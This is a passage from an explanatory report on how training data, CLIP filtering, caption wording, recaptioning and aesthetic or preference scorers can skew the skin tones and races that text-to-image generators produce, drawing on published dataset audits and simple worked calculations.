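A detector first drew boxes around 277 million people. The researchers dropped boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, which left about 200 million boxes in 107.5 million images. That was too many to label by hand, so they trained a classifier. To find training examples, they searched the alt text for words connected with seven groups: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. Three vision-language models labelled a sample of 7 million results, and the researchers kept a box only if all three labels matched the group searched for. They chose 25,000 examples per group,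 plus 25,000 that all three models called unclear. The classifier then labelled every box.

The classifier was right on 87.4% of held-out examples, but these were easy cases because three models had already agreed on them. For a harder test, two people labelled 648 images. Their agreement with each other was 0.654, and their average agreement with the classifier was 0.638. The classifier therefore matched a human labeller about as closely as a second human did, and a better classifier wouldn't help much while people disagree this often. Much of the disagreement was about choosing between White, Latino and Middle Eastern, or between East Asian and Southeast Asian.

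The classifier labelled more than half of all boxes unclear. It labelled about 28% White, roughly four times as many as Black, the next largest group. Girrbach and colleagues ran the same procedure on CC12M, another crawled dataset, and found a similar mix with somewhat more White people.

The unclear boxes make the true White share very uncertain. Suppose exactly half the boxes are unclear. The White share is then 78% if everyone in them is White, 28% if no one is, and 56% if they resemble the people with labels. "28% White" and "mostly White" can therefore both be fair descriptions of the same data, but quoting only the 28% makes LAION-400M sound much more diverse than it probably is.

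The unclear boxes may contain a smaller share of White people than the labelled ones. When Girrbach and colleagues accepted only labels the classifier was confident about, the White share rose, so the less certain labels were more often non-White. If this pattern continues into the unclear boxes, 56% is too high. However, Garcia and colleagues' crowd workers labelled 62.5% of the people in CC3M as White, using photographs that the researchers had checked by hand. A White share of around 50% to 60% seems likely for this type of data, but this is a rough estimate of race, not skin tone.

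The labels are more informative about role skew, because comparisons between captions depend less on the overall shares. Girrbach and colleagues retrieved every image whose alt text contained one of 63 crime-related words and excluded those in which race was unclear or mixed. They then compared each group's share of the remaining images with its share of the whole dataset.

| Perceived group | Change in share when the alt text has a crime word |
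|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| East Asian | −22% |
| White | −22% |

A generator that learned these pairings would tend to produce more Black and Middle Eastern people for prompts about crime, which fits the dark-skinned inmates and felons found in audits of generated images. But the pattern doesn't follow skin tone closely, since the increase is not largest for Black people and is only small for South Asian people. News coverage of war and terrorism is a more likely explanation for the Middle Eastern figure, especially since "terrorist" is on the word list and weapons and the military are among the topics most typical of Middle Eastern men in the dataset.

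The word list is also rather imprecise. "Arrest" and "prosecution" can accompany a picture of a police officer or a lawyer, and "battery" a picture of an electrical battery. Such noise should weaken a real association more than it creates a false one, so the direction of the result is probably right.

Girrbach and colleagues also looked for the topics most typical of each group. For White people these included health, ageing, pregnancy and flowers, while many of the other groups' topics were about a region's religion, sport or traditions. This could contribute to default skew, because a user who asks for a pregnant woman or an elderly man without naming an appearance is requesting a subject for which the dataset leans White. The researchers also tested whether such counts predict the bias of trained models, but their results for race were inconclusive.

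### MONET, and the data that outsiders can't inspect

The most recent direct audit of skin tone in an open training set found a different distribution from CC3M's. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) reduced 2.9 billion pairs, mostly from LAION and another crawl called COYO, to 103.8 million. They then had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, describe a random sample of about 5 million images, including the Fitzpatrick type of any people in them. The labels concentrated around types III and IV, with both lighter and darker skin under-represented.

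In CC3M, by contrast, nearly half of the people were type II. The datasets differ, since Aubin and colleagues removed low-resolution images, removed images with low aesthetic scores from the two large crawls, LAION and COYO, and added photographs from Flickr. But about 65 million of MONET's images come from those crawls, which are much like CC3M, so it would be surprising if selection alone had shifted the most common skin tone that far.

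The labelling method is a more likely cause. The researchers instructed Qwen3-VL to give the *mean* skin type in the image. A photograph of two friends with types II and V would be labelled 3.5, in the middle of the scale, although neither friend has medium skin. The model may also give middle values when it is uncertain. Nobody checked the labels by hand, and the researchers suggest comparing them with labels from other models or human reviewers.

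Both audits show that the darkest skin types are underrepresented. Types V and VI are scarce in MONET, and in CC3M they must make up less than 17.5%, since that figure includes type IV. Whether very light skin is scarce or common in web data is unclear, which makes amplification hard to measure. A generator that produces mostly type II skin shows a large shift towards light skin if its training images are mostly types III and IV, but no shift if they are mostly type II.

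Outsiders can't make this comparison for the generators that most people use. They can't download the data behind Google's and OpenAI's current generators, so they can't repeat the LAION or MONET audits on it. OpenAI also hasn't released the 400 million pairs it used to train CLIP or formally described how it filtered them. Around 2022, companies still reported totals, such as 650 million pairs for OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and 860 million for Google's Imagen. Developers of openly released models can also disclose little about their training data. Aubin and colleagues quote a breakdown of Qwen-Image's private training data, in which 12.9% of the images show people, 27.4% design and 7% food, but it doesn't cover what the people look like.

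### How CLIP filtering works

LAION-400M had already been through a CLIP filter when Girrbach and colleagues labelled it, so its mix of people reflects both the web and the filter. For each pair, such as the wedding portrait from Leicester and its alt text, the filter takes CLIP's vector $v$ for the picture and $u$ for the text and computes their cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

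The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real pairs score far below 1 even when the text is accurate, so the thresholds are low. The LAION team kept pairs above 0.3 for LAION-400M and above 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. If the Leicester portrait scored 0.29, it would enter LAION-5B but not LAION-400M. The DataComp team kept the top 30% of pairs, which put the threshold at 0.281 for one version of CLIP and 0.243 for a larger one. The developers chose these thresholds because models trained on the remaining pairs did better on standard tests, such as naming the object in a photograph.

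A small difference in scores between groups can change who remains after filtering. If scores follow a bell curve and the filter keeps 30% of pairs, a group whose scores average a tenth of a standard deviation below everyone else's would have about 27% of its pairs kept. It would lose 11% of the pairs it would otherwise have kept. A stricter filter increases this loss. LAION-5B kept roughly a tenth of its raw pool, and at that level the group would lose about 17%.

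CLIP scores could differ between groups because of the caption, the image or the pairing of the two. CLIP learned from English captions, so it probably gives Hindi captions lower scores, whoever is in the image. The pairing can matter even when the captions are in English. Wolfe and Caliskan, cited by Hong and colleagues, found that CLIP associates images of white people more strongly with being American. A CLIP filter would therefore score the caption "American bride" higher with a photo of a white bride than with one of a Black bride, and might remove only the photo of the Black bride.

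### Whom the filter removed from DataComp

Hong and colleagues applied a CLIP filter with a threshold of 0.243 to the 12.8 million pairs in the small version of CommonPool. They then compared pass rates, the share of each group's images that survived. The overall pass rate was 30%.

The alt text was little use for identifying race, because the words "black" and "white" overwhelmingly described clothing. The researchers therefore took 100,000 images and kept the roughly 11,000 in which Amazon's face-analysis service found exactly one face. They compared each face's CLIP vector with those of faces from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race, and labeled each image with the race of its closest matches.

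By this method, 66.8% of the images were labeled White before filtering. The filter removed images labeled Asian most often, followed by White, Latino and then Black. It passed 35% of the images of Black men and 29% of those of Black women, compared with about 26% of all images that the researchers labeled by gender in the same way. If 26% was also the average for images with a race label, filtering made Black men about a third more common in the data and Black women about a tenth more common.

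This is the opposite of what we would expect if the filter simply discarded whoever was already scarce. One possible reason is that different groups appear in different settings on the web. Basketball, football and championships are among the topics most typical of Black men in LAION-400M, and sports photographs often have specific captions that CLIP can match easily. Hong and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They note that a group's pass rate may depend on how the websites it appears on write alt text, and leave a causal test for later work. Such a test would have to keep the caption and the scene fixed and change only the person.

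The race labels and the filter both rely on CLIP vectors, so an image that CLIP represents poorly could both receive the wrong label and fail the filter. The audit also didn't measure skin tone, so its pass rates wouldn't reveal whether a filter that kept more images of Black people favoured the lighter-skinned people among them. Losing Asian images wouldn't necessarily make the remaining skin tones lighter, because many East Asian people have light skin.

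The evidence that filtering removes a larger share of already scarce groups is stronger for language and region. In a random sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of these passed the filter, compared with 30% of all captions. English therefore grew from about a third of the data to about 57%, while only 20% of captions in other languages passed on average. Among these, Spanish, Dutch, French and other western European languages had the highest pass rates. Rarer languages generally had lower pass rates, an effect Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification.

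Images from non-Western country domains, and from servers in non-Western countries, also passed less often. Language explains a good part of these regional differences but apparently not all, since they shrank but in some comparisons remained when the researchers looked only at English captions. Using gender labels from Amazon's service, the researchers also found that images of men outnumbered images of women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards.

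Regional filtering should remove many people with brown or dark skin, since it removes pictures from Indian or Nigerian websites. The size of this effect is unknown, and the higher pass rate for Black people, many of whom probably appear on American websites, could offset it. The dataset could end up with a fair number of Black Americans and very few Africans, while its average skin tone might hardly change. The range of places, clothes and occupations in which it shows dark skin would change, however, and this matters more for role skew than for default skew.

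CommonPool already had a White majority before CLIP filtering, so the filter is not the main source of it. The earlier removal of abusive text may have contributed. Hong and colleagues didn't audit the classifiers used for that step, but they cite research in which hate-speech detectors wrongly flagged text by African Americans more often. Later selection can also affect who appears in training data. Many developers now start with filtered LAION data, as Aubin and colleagues did for nearly half of MONET, and then select again by aesthetic score.

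### Generated images in the training data

Some training images also come from earlier generators, and they can end up in the data by accident. Someone might generate an image of "a smiling doctor" and post it on a website with the prompt as alt text, where a crawler collects the pair. Because the prompt didn't mention skin tone, the new training example links "doctor" with the earlier generator's default skin tone. Such pairs may also pass CLIP filters easily. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, note that Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with CLIP, which ties the image closely to the caption's CLIP vector.

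Developers also add generated images on purpose. About 13% of MONET, or 13.8 million images, comes from three generators, because Aubin and colleagues found that a moderate amount of generated data made pictures match their captions better. One of the generators, FLUX.1-schnell, supplied 4.4 million of these images. In Mucher and colleagues' audit, it gave Black people lighter skin than Stable Diffusion 3.5 did. Unlike an ordinary crawl, MONET labels the source of each image, so users can remove the generated ones.

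A simple calculation shows how far the feedback could go. Suppose that 10% of people in real photographs have dark skin, and that a generator always produces dark skin at 0.6 times the rate in its training data. Let a fraction $\alpha$ of each new training set come from the previous generator. If $d_n$ is the share of dark skin in training set $n$, then

$$d_{n+1} = (1-\alpha)\,10\% + \alpha \cdot 0.6\, d_n$$

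With $\alpha$ at 13%, as in MONET, the share falls from 10% to 9.5% in the first round and settles at about 9.4%. With half the data generated, it settles at about 7.1%. It falls towards zero only if new training sets contain no real photographs. Feedback can therefore make an existing skew worse, but including real photographs in each new training set limits the effect. The factor of 0.6 is invented, and a generator that didn't amplify the skew would cause no drift.

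Chen and colleagues tested a single round of this process. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate a new image for each caption in CC3M and COCO, then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the original images with generated ones. They trained a CLIP model on each version of CC3M, which has about 2.8 million image-caption pairs. They then gave each model captions from real CC3M images and measured how often the right image was among its top five choices, separately for images of people with lighter and darker skin. The gap between the two groups stayed the same whatever share of the training images was generated. When they tested the models on COCO images instead, the gap rose and fell with no clear trend.

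They also trained two captioning models, which write descriptions of images, on the versions of COCO. To measure bias, they masked any words that would reveal a person's skin tone and had a classifier guess the skin tone from the rest of the caption. The score below is how much better the classifier did on the model's captions than on the original human-written captions. A higher score means the model ties skin tone more closely to other details.

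| Share of COCO images replaced | ClipCap | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The rise in ClipCap's score is weak evidence of amplified skin-tone bias, although Chen and colleagues interpret it that way. Most of the rise is at the two ends, and the other model's score moved by up to 1.6 points without any trend, which gives an idea of how much such scores can vary by chance. ClipCap's captions also became much worse when all the images were generated, so the last figure comes from a model that was failing in other ways.

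Chen and colleagues plausibly suggest that there was no clear effect because the original datasets were already very unequal. In the part of CC3M they tested on, which has skin-tone labels, 3,166 images showed people with lighter skin and 318 showed people with darker skin. If Stable Diffusion's images have about the same ratio, replacing the photographs with them changes little. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also often blurred faces, which gives a model less skin to learn from, though newer generators rarely have this problem.

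The experiment didn't train an image generator, so it provides little direct evidence about the skin tones that a second generation would produce. Aubin and colleagues did train generators on mixtures of real and generated images, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by object. Their measure of variety stayed at about 0.59 with up to 75% generated images and dropped to 0.47 when all the images were generated. As in the calculation above, including some real photographs prevented the collapse. But the measure compares whole pictures, mostly of animals and objects, so a generator could lose its darkest skin tones without visibly changing the score.

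## How captions name or omit skin tone

A generator trained on images balanced by skin tone could still favour light skin if the captions mentioned skin tone more often for darker-skinned people. The generator learns the probability of an image given its caption. If caption writers called lighter-skinned doctors "a doctor" and darker-skinned ones "a Black doctor", the prompt "a doctor" would mostly match pictures of lighter-skinned people.

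Linguists call this asymmetry markedness. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) explains that speakers don't need to state the unmarked category, which is the default, but do name the marked ones. The idea began in grammar, and social scientists later applied it to whiteness and masculinity. Balestri uses it to interpret why generators produce mostly white people for "a person". That pattern doesn't show that captions are responsible, since a shortage of dark-skinned people in the training images would have the same result.

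### Balanced pictures, uneven captions

A hypothetical training set has 1,000 pictures of doctors, 500 with lighter skin and 500 with darker skin. The caption writers mention skin or race for 200 of the darker-skinned doctors (40%) and 10 of the lighter-skinned ones (2%). The other 790 captions are just "a doctor", and 490 of them describe lighter-skinned people and 300 describe darker-skinned people. A model that learned these image-caption pairs perfectly would give darker skin to 38% of the doctors it produced for the prompt "a doctor", even though half the doctors in its training images have darker skin.

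More generally, let $d$ be the share of darker-skinned people in the images, and let $m_D$ and $m_L$ be the shares of darker- and lighter-skinned people whose captions mention skin or race. The share of darker-skinned people among the plain captions is then

$$\frac{d\,(1-m_D)}{d\,(1-m_D)+(1-d)(1-m_L)}$$

The formula depends on how many people in each group have captions that omit their skin tone. Captions could name dark skin twenty times as often as light skin and barely change the default, as long as they rarely name either.

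Uneven captions also affect requests for a particular skin tone. In the example, the model can learn what a Black doctor looks like from 200 captioned pictures, but has only 10 for a white doctor. The same captions could both push the default towards light skin and make the generator worse at producing light skin on request. This might help explain why FLUX.1-dev did worst at the light end in Lu's test of named skin tones, though that test didn't cover captions.

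The example probably overstates the effect on the default, because a network doesn't learn each caption separately. "A Black doctor" contains the word "doctor", so those 200 pictures also influence what the model produces for "a doctor", which should pull the result back towards 50%. Users and auditors also rarely word their prompts like captions, and this mismatch can change the output.

### What human annotators write

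The clearest evidence of uneven naming comes from datasets captioned by paid crowd workers. One of these, Flickr30K, has over 30,000 photographs with five descriptions each. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, van Miltenburg (2016) sorted by hand all 697 pictures whose descriptions contain the word "baby" and counted 504 white, 66 Asian and 36 Black babies. A search for phrases such as "black baby" and "white baby" found ethnic or racial terms for 5 of the white babies (about 1%), 3 of the Asian babies (about 5%) and 4 of the Black babies (about 11%).

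Even for these 12 babies, the workers often disagreed about whether to mention ethnicity. Only one of the five descriptions of each white baby mentioned it, compared with an average of two for the Black babies and three for the Asian babies (where the term sometimes described the mother). Among all descriptions, the rates were about 0.2% for white babies, 2.7% for Asian babies and 4.4% for Black babies. These numbers are small, and the search would have missed other wordings, such as "African infant".

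Very few of the terms describe skin tone. Captions mention a "dark-skinned baby" in one picture and a "fair-skinned baby" in another, while the rest use words like "Asian", "black" and "African-American". Van Miltenburg also noticed that workers called many dark-skinned people African-American whether or not the photograph came from the United States. Such captions teach a model racial labels that cover a wide range of skin tones, but teach it little about words such as "tan" or "medium brown".

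The pattern also appears in Dutch and German. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared English, German and Dutch descriptions of the same 1,014 Flickr30K images, with 5,070 descriptions in each language. Workers in all three languages often used terms such as "black", "dark-skinned" or "Asian" for people who weren't white. The Dutch and German workers called someone white only to contrast them with a person of another ethnicity in the same picture. The English descriptions had just five exceptions.

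Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that white is the unmarked default because white people are the majority in all three countries. Anecdotes from other datasets support this. English-speaking annotators described a woman in one photograph as Asian, while Chinese annotators called her middle-aged. Japanese workers who captioned mostly European and American photographs kept writing "foreign" and "overseas" until the researchers told them to stop. The default in a set of captions probably depends on who wrote them, so a generator trained on captions from Chinese annotators might have a different default even with the same images.

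Workers in the three-language study also often mentioned ethnicity when people wore traditional dress, such as dancers from South-East Asia or Scotsmen in kilts. If captions name ethnicity mainly in pictures like these, the generator will learn to associate the ethnic term with the costume. Workers also marked light skin indirectly, with words like "blonde" and "brunette". This works against the asymmetry, because a picture captioned "a blonde doctor", like one captioned "a Black doctor", is not among those captioned only "a doctor".

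COCO's human captions show the same asymmetry at much lower rates. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky searched the captions for racial terms and checked ambiguous words like "white" by hand. They estimate that annotators named race for 0.03% of people who appear white and 0.54% of people who appear Black. When annotators named a white person's race, the caption also mentioned someone of another race 26.9% of the time. The rates are estimates because the researchers had skin-colour labels only for COCO's validation images and assumed the training images had the same mix.

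An eighteen-fold difference sounds large, but putting the measured rates into the formula shows how little it would change the default.

| Captions that name race or skin (darker / lighter) | Darker-skinned share of plain captions if 50% of the images | If 10% of the images |
|---|---|---|
| COCO: 0.54% / 0.03% | 49.9% | 10.0% |
| Flickr30K babies, Black and white: 4.4% / 0.2% | 48.9% | 9.6% |
| Worked example: 40% / 2% | 38.0% | 6.4% |
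| More extreme example: 80% / 5% | 17.4% | 2.3% |

The captions in COCO and Flickr30K are good evidence that annotators treat white as the default, but captions like these couldn't cause much skew toward light skin in images generated from prompts that don't mention skin tone. To do that, they would have to mention dark skin or Blackness far more often.

Longer descriptions of people may well mention race or ethnicity. In *How Do We Talk About Other People?* (2019), Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues asked crowd workers in India and the United States to describe 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts against a white background. The workers gave each portrait ten tags, which were words or short phrases. Only 6% to 7% of the first tags referred to race, ethnicity, nationality or religion, but 38% of the full lists from India and 41% from the United States included at least one such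 tag.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary photographs, since the portraits show little else to describe. The tags also included more words for skin tone. Workers in India gave one Latino man "brown skin" and "wheatish skin", and called one white woman "fair". So people do sometimes name light skin when they have to list ten things about a face. Otterbacher and colleagues conclude that workers often find different things worth mentioning depending on the person's race and gender.

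### What alt text records

Alt text on web pages usually isn't written to describe a person's appearance. The Leicester wedding photographer's "Bride laughing, June 2019" records an event and a date. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from crawled data, including a watch captioned only with a product code and a truck captioned with the word "productivity" three times. Alt text like this omits skin tone for everyone. Captions probably name skin tone more often where appearance or identity is the point of the picture, as on stock-photo sites, where buyers find images by search term, or on pages about make-up.

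It is still unclear how often alt text names dark and light skin. A simple word count won't answer this, because Hong and colleagues found that "black" and "white" in crawled captions overwhelmingly describe clothing. Garcia and colleagues' skin-tone labels for CC3M would allow a proper count if someone checked what each colour word refers to.

*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) describes how CC3M's creators replaced names in the alt text with general labels, so that an actor's name became "actor". In raw alt text, a celebrity's name works rather like a marker, because a picture captioned with the name alone teaches the model about that person and not about the word "actor". After the replacement, the same picture influences what the model generates by default for "actor", which could make the default skin tone lighter or darker, depending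 on which famous people the dataset contains. The issue doesn't arise in COCO, whose annotators were told not to give people proper names.

### What captioning models write

Many developers now replace web captions with machine-written ones, as the Lens team did with GPT-4.1. Captioning models differ in whether and how they describe skin, and their descriptions have changed over time.

Older captioning systems mostly left race out. Zhao and colleagues trained six of them on COCO, and five produced no racial terms. Rarity in the training captions doesn't fully explain this. One system, AoANet, never used "Japanese", which appeared 69 times in those captions, but used "soaked" six times, even though it appeared only 61 times. The sixth system, Transformer, used racial terms in 2 captions and cultural terms in 12. For 10 of these 14 images, no human caption contained such a term, and some of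 the terms Transformer produced were wrong.

Four of the six systems still scored 1.9 to 3.2 points higher on CIDEr for images of lighter-skinned people. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches human captions. The gap is small, since these systems' overall scores were above 90, and the two weaker systems showed no significant gap. No system showed a noticeable difference on SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relationships that captions mention. The systems therefore seem to have recognised what was in both groups' images about equally well, but their phrasing was slightly closer to human phrasing for lighter-skinned people.

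To separate differences in wording from differences in scenery, Zhao and colleagues masked out the people and matched each picture of a darker-skinned person with the most similar scene showing a lighter-skinned person. They kept the closest 40% of pairs, or 876 images. They then used a simple classifier to predict the skin-colour group from which of 100 common words each caption used, excluding racial terms. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 61.8 on the human captions and between 62.8 and 68.0 on the machine captions. In AoANet's captions, for example, "road" was a stronger predictor of darker skin than "street" was.

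The researchers take this as a sign that more advanced systems vary their wording more between groups. The evidence for a trend is weak, because the margins of error are as wide as four points and the simplest system (65.9) scored higher than one of the newest (64.4). But a captioner that never mentions race can evidently still describe different groups in somewhat different words, and a generator trained on its captions could learn weak links between ordinary words and skin tone.

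Newer vision-language models, which can hold a conversation about an image, name race more readily, but unevenly. For *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used the image generator Midjourney to make sets of four nearly identical pictures, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in the same scene. They gave ten of these sets to four open models, with six open-ended requests for each picture. The models often used "African-American" and "Black" in text about Black people, but didn't use "Caucasian" or "white" for white people. Differences in setting can't explain this. However, only one of the six requests asked for a description. The others asked for things like a backstory or a first-person account, where race may come up more often than in a caption.

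The same experiment shows how a captioner could add bias about people's roles. When the person pictured wore an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models associated the Black man with words about crime or prison, and none did this with the white woman. One model described her as feeling like "a hard worker and professional". If a developer used captions like these for training, they would pair "prisoner" with the Black man's picture and "worker" with the white woman's, even though the images were balanced.

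In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested more widely used models on 700 photographs from Google Images, divided evenly among five racial groups, two genders and seven occupations. Each model described each photograph 16 times. The researchers looked for words that a model used significantly more often for one group than for white people. They report that "Black" and "Asian" are prominent in descriptions of Black and Asian people, while "white" appears far less often in descriptions of white people.

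Their word lists suggest large differences between models. Among the ten or so most distinctive words for Black people, Gemini 1.5 Pro had "African-American" and "Black", and LLaMA 3.2 had "skin" and "dark". GPT-4o's list had no words for race or skin, but it included "braids" and "tattoos". A generator could learn to associate "braids" with dark skin, which would fit the effect of braided hair on FLUX.1-dev in Lu's test. The lists can't provide rates for the formula because they don't show how often a model used each word, and some words, such as "peppers", reflect what else was in the photographs.

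If models like Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaMA 3.2 name dark skin in a large share of their captions, machine captions could skew an image generator's default skin tones much more than COCO's human captions. Captions from a model like GPT-4o might cause little skew, at least through direct naming. The choice of captioning model may matter more than whether the captions are written by humans or machines. CLIP, which many developers use to filter the image-caption pairs, also tends to treat white as the default.

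### What recaptioning could repair or worsen

Recaptioning the pictures of the 1,000 doctors could produce very different training data depending on whether and how the captioning model describes skin tone.

| What the captions do | Plain "a doctor", lighter | Plain "a doctor", darker | Skin named, lighter | Skin named, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions | 490 | 300 | 10 | 200 |
| Name nobody's skin | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
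| Name everybody's skin | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Name everybody's, then delete it from a random half | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Name darker skin 80% of the time, lighter skin 5% | 475 | 100 | 25 | 400 |

Removing mentions of skin tone from every caption removes the default skew that came from the captions, but it also leaves the model with no examples from which to learn what "dark skin" means. Role skew might fall while rendering skew gets worse. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that dataset collectors could tell annotators not to include racial terms, but they were concerned with captioning systems, which don't have to draw a skin tone on request.

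Describing everyone's skin tone in the training captions should help a model follow requests for a particular tone. But it makes the output less predictable when a prompt such as "a doctor" omits skin tone, because the model wasn't trained on captions that omit it. Deleting the skin description from a random half of the captions would avoid this, as long as the deletion doesn't depend on skin tone. The images with shortened captions would then show the same mix of people as the full dataset, including any shortage of dark-skinned people, which changing captions can't fix.

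Both of these options need a captioner that labels skin tone accurately, and current models aren't very good at it. The open models in Lu's test were wrong more than half the time and tended to label medium skin as too light. A generator trained on such labels would learn that "light" includes much medium skin, so it might produce darker skin than the user asked for.

The last row of the table shows what could happen if a captioner exaggerates the habits of human annotators. Only 17% of plain "a doctor" captions would describe darker-skinned people, compared with 38% originally. The 80% and 5% are invented, but captioning models do learn from earlier captions. BLIP2, which Nguyen and colleagues used to recaption web images, was trained on COCO, LAION-400M and captions written by its predecessor.

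Captioners also tend to lose rare details. Wang and colleagues note that most captioning systems learn to produce the most likely caption, and therefore give many different images the same generic one, such as "A person playing tennis." When Nguyen and colleagues compared BLIP2 before and after extra training on COCO, the number of different three-word sequences in a million captions fell from 2.72 million to 1.97 million. Skin-tone words are so rare in COCO that they would probably disappear too. A developer who wants them in the captions would probably have to request them explicitly, and the instructions for Lens didn't include such a request.

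### Tests of recaptioned training data

Few studies have measured how recaptioning affects racial groups differently. Nguyen and colleagues did, although they tested a classifier and not a generator. They trained one CLIP model on web captions and another on BLIP2 captions, each time keeping the 30% of image-caption pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. They then had each model classify the gender of faces from FairFace, a dataset with race and gender labels. The table gives the percentage of faces each model classified correctly.

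| Group | Web captions | BLIP2 captions |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 20.3 | 36.9 |
| White women | 47.1 | 70.8 |
| Black men | 93.0 | 87.2 |
| White men | 88.8 | 73.7 |

The paper emphasises the improvement for women, which is large in every racial group. But white women gained more than Black women, so the gap between them grew from 26.8 to 33.9 points. Much of the change also seems to come from the model labelling more faces "female", since accuracy for men fell at the same time. Averaged over both genders, accuracy for Black faces rose only from 56.7% to 62.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

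The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the captions either. Each model trained on the pairs that scored highest with its own captions, so the two models probably trained on partly different images. And a model that is better at recognising Black women as women won't necessarily generate them more often or with more accurate skin tones. The result is a reason to check recaptioned data for racial differences, but it is very weak evidence about the skin tones a generator would produce.

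No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a generator on the same images twice, changing only whether the captions name skin tone. Lu's extra training of SDXL changed both the images and the captions. Other researchers came closer by fine-tuning a generator with and without ethnicity words, but ethnicity isn't skin tone. Wilson and colleagues suggest limiting synthetic or augmented training data to make generated skin tones more varied, but this is a conjecture and doesn't distinguish machine-written captions from generated images.

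In medical imaging, *DermDiff* (2025) named the skin tone in every caption. It fine-tuned a generator already trained on LAION-400M, using close-up images of skin captioned with only the skin tone and the disease. This is easier than recaptioning web images, such as a photograph of a doctor in dim light, because the captions came from existing demographic records and the pictures show little besides skin.

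## Aesthetic and preference scorers

Developers usually judge image quality with a scorer, a model that takes an image and outputs a single number. An aesthetic scorer rates the image alone, while a preference scorer, also called a reward model, usually takes the prompt as well and predicts which of several generated images people would choose. Either kind could lighten a generator's default skin tone by giving lighter faces slightly higher scores.

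### How scorers work and where developers use them

Most scorers reuse a general image-text model. The widely used LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small network that turns an image's CLIP vector into a score from 1 to 10. Preference scorers also tend to start from CLIP or a similar model, which developers then train on human comparisons. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) describe the data behind several of these scorers.

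| Scorer | Starting model | Images that people judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | CLIP | Photographs, generated images and some web images | How much they liked each image |
| PickScore | CLIP | Pairs generated from users' own prompts | Which image they personally preferred |
| HPS (Human Preference Score) | CLIP | Sets of images from different generators | Aesthetic appeal, quality and match with the prompt |
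| ImageReward | BLIP | Sets of images generated from collected prompts | Match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |

A common way to train a preference scorer is to treat the difference between two scores as a prediction of how people will choose:

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two images. Suppose raters pick the lighter-skinned of two otherwise similar faces 52% of the time. The best-fitting scores then differ by 0.08, so the scorer learns a small bonus for lighter skin even if no rater thought about skin.

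Developers use scorers in four ways. Before training, they drop images that score below a threshold, as the Lens and Mage-Flow teams did. After the main training, they tune the generator towards images with higher scores, which changes it for every user. When someone enters a prompt, a program can adjust the random noise from which sampling starts until the resulting image scores well. It can also generate several images and show only the one with the highest score (best-of-n selection). In the first use, the scorer mostly rates photographs, while in the other three it rates generated images. This difference affects how to interpret the evidence.

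### Why small differences grow

Suppose a fifth of a generator's portraits show dark skin. Suppose also that scores within each group follow bell curves of the same width, but the average for dark-skinned portraits is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. This gap is small enough that a randomly chosen dark-skinned portrait would still score higher than a randomly chosen light-skinned one 44% of the time.

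Selecting the best of n images makes the gap matter more, much as a strict CLIP filter does, because the winners come from the top end of both curves, where the lower curve thins out faster. If $p$ is the share of dark-skinned portraits, $\delta$ the gap in standard deviations and $m_n$ the average highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve, the share among the winners is approximately

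$$p - p(1-p)\,\delta\, m_n$$

The value of $m_n$ is 0 for a single image, about 1.0 for four and about 2.5 for a hundred. In the example, portraits of dark-skinned people fall from 20% of the images to about 17% with best-of-4 selection, 15% with best-of-10 and 13% with best-of-100. An aesthetic filter that keeps only the top image in 2,000 would reduce the share to about 11%.

Tuning can widen the gap further. One common method rewards high scores but penalises the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. If tuning fully achieves this objective, each image's original probability is multiplied by $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is its score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If light-skinned portraits scored 0.1 higher than otherwise identical dark-skinned ones, and $\beta$ were also 0.1, the odds of generating a light-skinned portrait would rise by a factor of 2.7, and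 the dark-skinned share would fall from 20% to about 8%.

These calculations show that a small gap is enough to cause a noticeable skew, but not whether real scorers have such a gap or in which direction it runs.

### Whose taste the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor learned

Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the German non-profit LAION, built the predictor alone. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used code, datasets, a blog post and an unlisted video to work out how he did it.

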